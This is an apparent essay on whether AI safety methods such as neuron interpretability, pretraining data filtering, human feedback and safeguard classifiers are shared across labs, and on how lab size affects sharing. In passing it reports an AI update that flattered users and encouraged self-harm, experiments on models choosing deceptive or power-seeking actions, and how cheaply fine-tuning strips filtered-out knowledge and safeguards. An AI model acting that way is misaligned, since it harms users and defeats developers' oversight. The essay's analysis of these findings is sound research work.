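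*I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, reports Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata got similar results from larger models such as Kimi K3. In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a new estimate of about 70%, from a random sample of 500.

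As thezvi points out, the old and new percentages are not directly comparable because they come from different methods and standards. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and worked on both Gemma Scope releases, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Nanda as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda also worries that neurons could do something dangerous in combination even if each one looks harmless. This is a serious problem for proving a model safe by labelling its neurons, but less of a problem for finding out why a model misbehaved.

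Goodfire sells interpretability, so it gains if people believe that models are easy to understand. But other groups have reached similar conclusions. Nine months before Cammarata's essay, Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoders do. About 100 neurons were enough to control how a model handled subject-verb agreement. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they fire.

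In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested the main objections to studying neurons. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's activations as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron looks like a strange mixture from its inputs alone, because it fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" each time.

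*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons with trained tools on open-weight models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained tools at steering a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

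These results suggest that preparing interpretability tools for each new model could become less expensive, although nobody seems to have measured this. A lab that could work directly with neurons would not need to store petabytes of activations or train hundreds of autoencoders. University researchers might gain more than labs, because they could start studying a new open-weight model the day it is released instead of waiting for someone to train autoencoders for it.

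Someone would still have to pay to find out what each neuron does, and the labels for one model don't apply to another. At an assumed 10 cents per neuron, using AI agents to label every neuron would cost about $31,000 for GPT-2 XL and $500,000 for a model with 5 million neurons. A lab could spend less by labelling only the neurons that matter for a particular question. It might also be able to keep many labels when it updates a model, because Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses what neurons already do.

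Cheaper preparation would make shared methods more useful to labs, since each lab would pay less to apply them. It wouldn't help outsiders study Claude or GPT, because they would still need access to the models' activations. A lab that relies on linear probes would also save little, because probes are already much cheaper to train than autoencoders.

### Have labs used each other's tools before a release?

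xAI named Petri in a safety report, but there doesn't seem to be a comparable public case for interpretability, in which a developer used another lab's tool to help decide whether to release a model or reported its results in a system card. One may exist, since system cards are long and developers don't have to name all the software they use. But the fact that a tool is free to download is not evidence that any lab relies on it.

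The clearest cases of labs using each other's interpretability work come from research. Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope 2 with methods from Anthropic and OpenAI, and several organisations worked together on circuit tracing. Anthropic has also used interpretability to investigate cybersecurity incidents as part of safety work on its own models, but there it was applying its own expertise.

Labs are unlikely to use each other's autoencoders before releasing a model, because an autoencoder built for one lab's model can't be applied to another's. General software is more promising, but leading labs have had their own interpretability teams for years and may prefer tools designed for their own systems. Smaller developers have more to gain from free software, if they have staff who can interpret the results.

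Independent evaluators could become the first to apply shared interpretability software to several labs' closed models. OpenAI has promised access to four of them. If that access includes activations, an evaluator could run the same software at OpenAI and at any other lab that grants similar access. Each lab would still have to pay for the parts specific to its own model, such as new transcoders or neuron labels.

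## Are safety methods for training public goods across labs?

A lab can download a rival's testing program and run it the same day, but to use a rival's training method, it has to train a model, usually on its own data and at its own expense. Training methods are also easier to keep secret, because a lab can use them without revealing how they work. This applies to both pre-training and post-training, the later stages in which developers shape how a model answers people.

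### How labs filter training data

The best-studied safety method for pre-training is to remove dangerous material from the training text. A model that never learned how to make a virus more infectious can't explain it from memory, however cleverly someone asks.

Finding the material is difficult, because the text may run to hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a procedure that avoids examining most of them closely:

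1. An AI model extracts key terms, such as "pathogen", from about 24,000 documents on biology that could be misused.
2. A program searches all the training text for these terms. Any document with fewer than two of them stays in, which takes care of more than 90% of documents.
3. A classifier reviews the rest. This is a small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that estimates the probability that a document is dangerous.
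4. The team discards documents that score above a chosen threshold.

A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless biology text. A developer that wants a stricter filter can skip the classifier and discard every document with two or more of the terms.

The classifier needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the model, but its share of processor time was higher. The whole filtering run occupied 80 high-end processors for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 processor-hours. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) later trained models of the same size on the same amount of text for *Alignment Pretraining*, and each run took about 20,000 processor-hours. Filtering therefore used about a seventh as much processor time as training. But filtering the same text takes the same processor time whatever the size of the model trained on it, so for a model ten times as large,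 the share would be about 1.4%.

### Two experiments in one month

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They trained one on unfiltered text. For another, they filtered the text with the keyword search alone, which removed more than 8% of documents. For a third, they also used the classifier in the last stage of training, to keep harmless documents that the keyword search had flagged.

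The team tested the models on questions about weapons-related but harmless biology from WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense did not decline.

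The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pre-training. However, they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a web search. Circuit breaking, a post-training technique that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, helped with this weakness. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

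Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in the same month, August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document worked best on artificial examples, but it was too expensive to use on all the training text. They chose a much smaller classifier, built with the method behind Anthropic's misuse classifiers, and read samples of what it flagged to check that it caught the right material. They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered.

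At the selected threshold, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. This is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance* provides, because the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the filter could not remove much. The questions also came from WMDP, where the wording of the answers can affect the score.

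Two teams ran much the same experiment on filtering training data, and O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that it was exciting to see them get similar results. The duplication had some value because the teams used different data and filters. A third lab deciding whether to filter its data would gain much less from repeating the experiment.

### How strong is the protection?

Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models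 also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which answers the common objection that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

Anyone who has the model's weights and the right data can undo the protection cheaply, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 of processor time, even for the largest model. They estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, assuming that the attacker has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model. For a model of that size, a couple of processors can run ten thousand training steps in a few hours. A closed model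 is better protected, since outsiders can't freely retrain it.

How well a filter works also depends on its target. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that removing an entire field of science gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic or trying to prevent a behaviour such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion. Casper and colleagues also cite the filter OpenAI used for its open-weight model gpt-oss as one that proved ineffective. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains that OpenAI had reused its filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It is hard to tell why the filtering had so little effect, because developers often don't report how much data they removed.

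Moonshot, a Chinese developer, applied the approach to hacking by removing material on finding software vulnerabilities from the later stages of training Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A test version without these measures scored 90.5% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the released version scored 81.0%. The effect was modest, perhaps because much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

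### Adding text instead of removing it

Developers can also use pre-training to influence how a model behaves. The text that models learn from includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice and colleagues tested whether models pick up such behaviour from this text. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and gave each a set of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it went against the developers' intentions.

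| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% documents on badly behaved AI | 51% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% documents on well-behaved AI | 9% |

The added documents were based on the test scenarios, so the low score could partly reflect memorisation. However, the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on separate scenarios that the documents did not cover. After all four versions had gone through the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples still chose badly less often than the ordinary one, at 9% compared with 34%. Adding the documents reduced average performance on general tests by up to 4 percentage points.

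After post-training, the version trained on extra stories about bad AI behaved better than the ordinary version, which doesn't fit the simple theory that models imitate whatever they read. The models were also fairly small and were choosing between written options, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to an agent doing real work.

Adding documents only in the last tenth of pre-training gave most of the benefit. A lab could therefore adapt the method to a model it has already trained, using perhaps 2,000 processor-hours instead of 20,000. But *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that, in ordinary use, models benefit from safety data introduced earlier, either at the beginning of pre-training or a fifth of the way through. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes regularly inserting short reflections on safety into the pre-training text, which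 would mean retraining an existing model from the start.

### What another lab can reuse

When labs filter or add training text, only one lab has to pay for some of the work, but every lab has to pay for the rest.

| Part of the work | Who has to pay for it |
|---|---|
| Designing the procedure | One lab, if it publishes a description |
| Finding out whether it works | One lab, if it publishes the results |
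| Keyword list, labelled examples and classifier | One lab, if it releases them |
| Documents about well-behaved AI | One lab, if it releases them |
| Choosing the threshold and the mixture of data | Each lab |
| Running the filter | Each lab, for each new body of text |
| Training | Each lab, for each model |

The results may be the most valuable part. To measure exactly what a filter does to its best model, a lab would have to pre-train that model twice, with and without the filter. If a run costs $100 million, hardly any lab will spend another $100 million on the comparison. (Moonshot could make its comparison more cheaply because it filtered only the later stages.) Labs therefore depend on smaller experiments. Training three models like those in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 60,000 processor-hours, or $180,000 at $3 an hour, and every lab can read the results for free.

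Published failures are useful to other labs too. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching a model false information about biological threats, and it worked no better than filtering alone. Chen and colleagues found that adding a review by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to their small classifier made the filter worse, even though Claude had done best on the artificial examples. Other labs can avoid spending money on either idea, even if nobody releases any code.

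A filter's classifier takes text as input, as Astroware's HaloGuard does, so it isn't tied to one model. OpenAI reused the GPT-4o filters, which shows that a filter can serve more than one model within a company. A rival could also use these filters if OpenAI released them, though their record with gpt-oss suggests that the rival might gain little.

The developer's own data is the hardest part to share. O'Brien and colleagues released their code, models and training data, but a leading lab would still train on its own data. It would have to choose a new filtering threshold, because the balance between catching dangerous text and losing useful text depends on the data. The commercial reasons for filtering may also weaken. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that, with enough computing, a language model can do best with no quality filter. A lab that acts on this finding would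 have to justify a filter on safety grounds alone.

### From human feedback to written rules

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example of a safety method that also turned out to help sell products. Delaney and colleagues recount that researchers first developed it for safety, and that it then made models much more helpful. A model with only pre-training continues whatever text it receives, while one also trained on human feedback is more likely to do what the user intends.

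Developers use people's comparisons of pairs of answers to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They adjust the scores so that

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

matches how often people prefer answer A to answer B. If A scores one point more than B, for instance, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that get high scores. The algorithm has been public since 2017, so no lab has to invent it again, but each lab still has to collect comparisons, train the reward model and adjust its own language model.

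Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, replaces many of the human comparisons with an AI model's judgements. Developers write a set of principles, called a constitution, and a model evaluates answers against it. Writing the principles is a fixed cost, whereas each human comparison costs money. Anthropic still uses a constitution, and says it post-trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, to be an assistant whose behaviour aligns with the values in that document.

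OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI used this method for gpt-oss. xAI's refusal training for Grok 4.20 resembled an OpenAI method, almost certainly this one.

These successors depend more on written rules and less on people's judgements of individual answers. That makes them easier to share, because a rival can read a published constitution or policy in an afternoon. But the rival still has to write a policy that suits its own model, produce examples and train on them, as xAI did.

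Some of the examples are public as well, but a free dataset saves a lab money only if it covers the problem the lab wants to solve. Tice and colleagues post-trained their models with 150,000 safety examples from three existing datasets. These examples were mostly about harmful requests from users, while the tests were about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. This mismatch may be why post-training sometimes made the models slightly worse.

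### Why useful safety methods are harder to share

If a safety method also improves the product, a lab has more reason to develop it and less reason to publish it. Suppose a method costs 10 to develop and reduces the lab's expected losses from misuse and accidents by 4. The lab won't develop it for that benefit alone. Now suppose the method also makes the model more helpful, which brings in another 12 as long as rivals don't have it. The total benefit is now 16, so the lab develops it. If the lab published the method and rivals caught up, the extra income might fall from 12 to 3. The total benefit would then be 7, which is less than the method cost to develop.

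The lab therefore develops the method and keeps it secret, so only its own users benefit from the added safety. Delaney and colleagues give the overlap between safety and usefulness as one reason why companies may leave safety research unpublished. They also cite national security and the effort of writing a paper.

However, labs have published a lot of this work. Of the 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that Delaney and colleagues counted, 31 were about improving human feedback, more than in any other category. If labs kept methods secret whenever they were useful, we would expect fewer. The count doesn't measure how much the companies held back, either by not publishing work or by leaving details out of papers. Publishing also has benefits that the example leaves out, such as improving a lab's reputation for safety and making it easier to hire researchers.

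Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour the parts of this research that will benefit them soon. They contrast human feedback with debate, in which two AI models argue and a person decides which is right. Debate might help people supervise systems they don't fully understand, but it does little for today's products. This fits Trout's argument that any shortage is likely to be in exploratory work.

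Labs might be able to reduce the overlap by training for safety separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that trained two versions of one pre-trained model, one for safety and one on a large scale for general ability. The final model then learned from both. A lab that works this way could in principle publish its safety training without revealing how it made the model more capable. But the report describes both kinds of training only in general terms, so separating them evidently isn't enough to get the details published.

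### Sharing the trained model

Releasing a model's weights passes on the result of training itself, which can save the recipient far more than a description would. When Tice and colleagues needed a model trained on ordinary text, they took the unfiltered one from *Deep Ignorance*. This saved them most of a training run, worth up to $60,000 at $3 per processor-hour. (O'Brien worked on both projects, but anyone could have done the same.)

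Released weights can also pass on a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on unrelated text, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents, and the dangerous knowledge did not return. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. A company that builds on a filtered model therefore gets the filter's protection without paying for the filtering, and possibly without knowing about it. Leading labs benefit less because they normally pre-train their own models.

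Safeguard models, such as HaloGuard, are more useful to competitors because they can screen requests and answers for any developer's model. Meta's Llama Guard is trained on a fixed list of harm categories. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes a more flexible model that judges content against a written policy supplied by the developer. The model's licence lets companies use it in commercial products.

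A developer using OpenAI's safeguard model can change its rules by editing the policy. Changing a classifier that has the rules trained into it takes more work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote its biology classifier's rules over several weeks, consulted experts, produced new training data, and then retrained and checked the classifier. A lab that uses OpenAI's model avoids the retraining but still has to write a good policy and pay the usual costs of running a classifier.

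Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the safeguard model. They can also retrain the main model, and Casper and colleagues report that people have made thousands of versions of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards. Developers also cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but it cannot recall copies of the larger gpt-oss model, which has had over 3 million downloads a month.

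The developer therefore has to look for problems before the release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports that the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking by fine-tuning it. The company concluded that even this version stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. The test is useful, but it can't account for techniques that attackers invent later.

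Anthropic and AE Studio, an AI company, have worked on a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release. AE Studio (2026) describes a model that keeps knowledge of subjects such as advanced virology in separate modules, which the developer can delete from the public version and keep in a version for trusted users. Both versions come from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. AE Studio reports that the method held up when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in. This claim calls for caution because it comes from a press release promoting the company's own research and because ordinary filters are cheap to undo. If the method works on large models, it would make releasing weights safer and cheaper.

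Released model weights fit the definition of a public good better than anything else in this area, because nobody can stop others, including people who want to misuse the model, from using a copy.

### Why training methods are easier to keep secret than tests

Training methods are non-rival, like other ideas. They may also keep their value better than test questions do, because a filter doesn't stop working when models learn about it. But their inventors can more easily keep others from using them.

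Much of an evaluation's value comes from showing the results to others. Customers and regulators who see a good score will want to know what the test measured, and outside evaluators need the test itself to run it. A training method, by contrast, is used entirely inside the lab. Outsiders see only the finished model, and they can't tell from its answers which documents the developer removed or which examples it trained on. A rival can imitate some of the model's behaviour by training on those answers, but it can't recover the developer's data filter that way.

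Labs often reveal that they use a method but keep the details private. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pre-training data for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Rivals could learn from this that filtering was practical, but not how to do it well.

The commercial case for this secrecy is much weaker for filters than for human feedback. A filter for weapons information doesn't make a chatbot more helpful, so a lab that published one would lose little income. The lab might still hold back because a list of dangerous terms could help attackers a little and a full account could reveal what is in its data. But it could publish the share of documents it removed and the effect on test scores with little risk of either. Anthropic published test scores in 2025,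 which gave other labs a second, independent result to compare with *Deep Ignorance*.

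## Do larger developers share more, and who gains from what they share?

Three developers publish most of the safety research from the leading AI companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, counts 127 safety papers by nine companies between 2023 and May 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 of them. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Meta had far more staff and revenue than Anthropic throughout that period but published only nine papers. No published study seems to estimate how a developer's size affects how much safety research it shares.

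### Why the same discovery is worth more to a large firm

A firm that pays for research once can use it on everything it sells. Clancy's *Big firms have different incentives* gives the example of a process that saves a carmaker $1 per car. The process is worth $10,000 to a firm that expects to sell ten thousand cars and $1 million to one that expects to sell a million. Economists call this advantage of larger firms cost spreading.

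Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, showed that a simple model of cost spreading can explain why larger firms in an industry do more research but get less out of each dollar they spend on it. Many economists had previously concluded that size gives a firm no advantage in research.

Suppose one project costs 100 and saves 1 per unit sold, while another costs 100 and saves only 0.1. A firm that sells 200 units will do only the better project. A firm that sells 2,000 units will do both, since even the weaker one saves it 200. The large firm spends 200 to cut its unit cost by 1.1, while the small firm spends 100 to cut its unit cost by 1. The large firm looks less productive only because its higher sales make the weaker project worth doing too.

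The right measure of output depends on the safety method. A cheaper filter for users' requests is worth most to the lab with the most traffic, but a testing tool is worth most to the lab that tests the most models, and that lab may have fewer customers.

In a second article, *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries* (1996), Cohen and Klepper compare new products with new processes. A new process is harder to sell on its own and brings in less new business, so its value depends more on how much the firm already sells. Safety methods that customers never see resemble processes in this respect, and they also tend to be hard for outsiders to observe. Clancy suggests that large firms may seem less innovative partly because they concentrate on improvements that are hard to observe, and a count of safety papers could miss much of a large lab's work for the same reason.

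### When one lab pays for everyone

Everyone can use a public good for free, whether or not they helped pay for it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that in some groups, one member gains more from such a good than it costs, so that member will provide it even if nobody else contributes.

In the earlier five-lab example, a tool cost 10 to build and 2 to adapt and was worth 8 to each lab, so no lab would build it alone. If the tool is worth 15 to one large lab, that lab can build and adapt it and gain 3. If it publishes the tool, the other four labs can each adapt it and gain 6. The large lab pays the whole development cost and gets 3 of the 27 that the five labs gain together. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small" in *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry on the theory.

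A large lab that pays for everyone will still build too little. Suppose an upgrade to the tool would cost 5 and be worth 3 to the large lab and 2 to each of the four others. The upgrade would be worth 11 to the labs together, but the large lab would lose 2 by paying for it alone.

Several labs can also fund safety research together if their combined gains exceed the cost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, such a subgroup can't punish free riders by refusing to provide the good, because it would hurt itself. But labs can share a tool only with those who paid for it, making it a club good, and so exclude free riders without losing the tool themselves.

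Olson's argument explains only part of this case, because it concerns goods that nobody can be kept from using, and a lab can keep a testing tool private. The large lab in the example gains 3 whether or not it publishes the tool, so its size explains why it built the tool but not why it shared it. The lab may have wanted a better reputation, for example, or hoped that outsiders would improve the tool.

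### Free tools still need skilled staff

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued around 1990 that doing research also helps a firm use other people's research, an ability they called absorptive capacity. A lab that does no safety research may therefore get little from what others publish. For example, if such a lab had to spend 9 to adapt a tool worth 8 to it, the lab would not use the tool even if it were free.

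The theory also gives labs a reason to keep doing research that their rivals could do for them. A lab that stops may save money at first, but over time it will find its rivals' papers harder to use.

Developers differ widely in their expertise. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that its safety centre has ten or more technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI listed separate teams or projects for interpretability, dangerous capabilities, oversight and several other subjects. A group of ten could probably run Petri, but it would struggle to train hundreds of autoencoders, as Google DeepMind did.

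Some tools take little expertise to use. The institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, yet xAI adapted Petri and used it to find a problem in its own model. Ready-to-run software may therefore be useful to developers who couldn't make much use of a paper.

### What the paper counts measure

Several groups have counted safety papers, and their methods affect which company ranks first. Delaney and colleagues searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by hand, then searched a preprint archive for papers with safety-related titles and a first author at one of the three. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Most were about human feedback or interpretability, and only 11% were about safety evaluations.

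The count leaves out anything a company released without a paper, so the labs may have shared more evaluations than the low figure suggests. The team later corrected a code error that had excluded some relevant papers from the first version. Since the count covers only three leading developers, it can't show whether smaller ones share less.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of safety research that includes the reliability of products already in use. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 as safety and reliability papers, with 383 from the companies (about 15% of the companies' papers) and 795 from the universities (about 12% of theirs). They did not search Meta's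 own website, so they probably missed some of its work.

The six universities published more, but other researchers cited the companies far more often. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities. This suggests that researchers find the companies' work useful, or at least notice it, but a citation doesn't show that a rival lab used a method on its own models.

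Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes uses and business risks, such as medical advice, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% of universities' papers. Large developers have more to share in this area than anyone else, because they hold the records of how people use their models and where the models fail. Universities can't collect those records, though they can write their own benchmarks.

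An informal count from January 2026 estimated how much of each company's published work concerns safety. It used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share seemed to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI.

Readers soon found problems with the count. It missed a separate site where Anthropic posts much of its safety work, including its report on testing OpenAI's models. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to chatbots, which makes its safety share look low. Labs also keep most of their work on improving their best models secret, so safety's share of their publications is weak evidence of its share of their work. The researcher who made the count agreed to redo it with the missing Anthropic posts.

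A larger tracker covers all 55,794 papers that three major machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research. That share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Anthropic ranks last of the three here but first in the Future of Life Institute's count, presumably because it publishes so much on its own websites instead of at conferences.

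The tracker also suggests that most safety researchers work outside the leading labs and other known safety organisations, companies and funders. It confirmed a link to one of these groups for only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text it could retrieve. That count is a minimum, since the search could miss some acknowledgements.

The closest to a direct test of size is a July 2026 study of AI start-ups worth over $1 billion. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis examined 317 of these companies. Of these, 166 had never led a research paper, while 16 accounted for about 60% of all the papers. There was almost no correlation (0.017) between a company's valuation and its number of papers. At OpenAI, only eight of about 4,500 employees had written five or more papers.

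However, the study counts research of every kind, and many of the start-ups don't develop large models. Because it samples only start-ups, it also can't show that AI start-ups publish less than established technology firms, although it is sometimes taken to mean that.

### How the leaders compare with the rest

The Future of Life Institute's count is the only one of these that compares the leading labs with smaller developers of general-purpose models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list of research up to July 2025, and the institute extended it. The list includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm and leaves out papers on hallucinations and safety reports on individual models. The institute also had independent experts grade each company on how openly it shares information.

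| Company | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | B+ |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | B− |
| OpenAI | 28 | B− |
| Meta | 9 | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | D |
| xAI | 0 | D |
| Z.ai | 0 | D |
| DeepSeek | 0 | D− |
| Mistral | 0 | D− |

The grades are only a rough measure of research because they also cover matters such as incident reporting and a company's position on regulation. The experts relied mostly on public documents, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. A company that does good work in private would therefore get a poor grade.

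DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, probably the smallest of the nine developers, published no papers on the list. This is consistent with a developer needing a certain size before it can do much safety research. But Meta and Alibaba Cloud, which belong to very large businesses, published far less than Anthropic. The institute also identified mentoring or funding programmes for outside safety researchers at all three leaders, but at none of the other six companies.

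Delaney and colleagues note that the founders of all three leading companies were partly motivated by reducing large-scale risks from AI. That shared motive, rather than size, could explain why these companies publish more than Meta, so comparing companies is a poor test of whether size affects how much a developer publishes.

Comparing each company with itself over time partly avoids this problem. Anthropic published 7 papers in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 20 in 2025, as it grew. OpenAI also grew quickly, but its count rose from 2 to 12 and then fell to 9. Google DeepMind's fell from 13 to 11 to 9. Growth evidently doesn't guarantee more papers, although a few borderline decisions about what to include could change such small numbers a lot.

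A count of papers also treats Gemma Scope, with its hundreds of autoencoders, the same as a short experiment, and it leaves out model releases. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all publish the weights of major models. DeepSeek also releases copies saved partway through training, which researchers can use to study how a model develops. Anthropic gives very few outsiders more than ordinary access to Claude. If sharing means letting others study a model, some developers at the bottom of the table share more than the one at the top.

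Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looks at what 13 organisations disclose about models already in use. It finds that leaders have made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, while the rest of the field has made limited progress. Leaders are also ahead in sharing information about how people use their models. Both groups have made moderate progress in sharing user feedback and research on the models' effects on society. The leaders are the organisations with the best practices, whatever their size, so the gap between them and the rest doesn't show that large developers share more.

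### Which lab is the largest?

A company's rank by size depends on what we measure. Fortune's *There are 372 AI unicorns right now, according to PitchBook* (2025) gives March 2025 valuations for three of the labs, which we can compare with the Future of Life Institute's paper counts for that year.

| Company | Valuation in March 2025 | Safety papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $157 billion | 9 |
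| Anthropic | $61.5 billion | 20 |
| xAI | $50 billion | 0 |

Anthropic published more than twice as many safety papers as OpenAI, though it was worth about two-fifths as much. xAI, which was worth four-fifths as much as Anthropic, published no safety papers.

Other measures of size give different rankings. Google has far more revenue and staff than OpenAI, but Google DeepMind is only one part of Google, and most of Google's revenue comes from advertising. xAI ranks higher by computing power than by staff because it built one of the world's largest computing clusters with a fairly small workforce. xAI also became part of a much bigger company when SpaceX bought it in February 2026, but it had still published no safety papers by the end of May.

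The theories also call for different measures of size. Cost spreading depends on the number of requests a lab serves or models it tests, while absorptive capacity depends on its safety staff. Computing power matters most for expensive work such as training autoencoders. The number of safety researchers is probably the best single predictor of how much a lab could share, but companies seldom publish comparable figures. That number is also partly a lab's choice, so a lab with many safety researchers may publish a lot because it cares about safety rather than because it is large. The largest developers also tend to be each other's closest rivals, which makes the effect of size even harder to isolate.

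### Who saves money when a lab shares a tool

The developer that produces shared research, those that use it and those that save most from it can all be different. Suppose four labs of different sizes could use a testing tool that again costs 10 to build, and the largest lab builds and publishes it.

| Lab | Value of the tool | Cost to adapt it | Gain if nobody shares | Gain if the largest lab shares | Difference |
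|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 30 | 2 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Medium-sized | 15 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| Small | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Small, no safety staff | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The medium-sized lab saves the most, because it would otherwise have built its own tool. The small lab spends 2 that it would not have spent before, but it gets a test it could not have justified building. The lab with no safety staff gains nothing unless someone makes the tool easier to adapt.

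The small lab's gain may matter more for safety than the medium-sized lab's. The medium-sized lab would have tested its models anyway, so sharing mainly saves it money, but it lets the small lab test models that would otherwise have gone untested.

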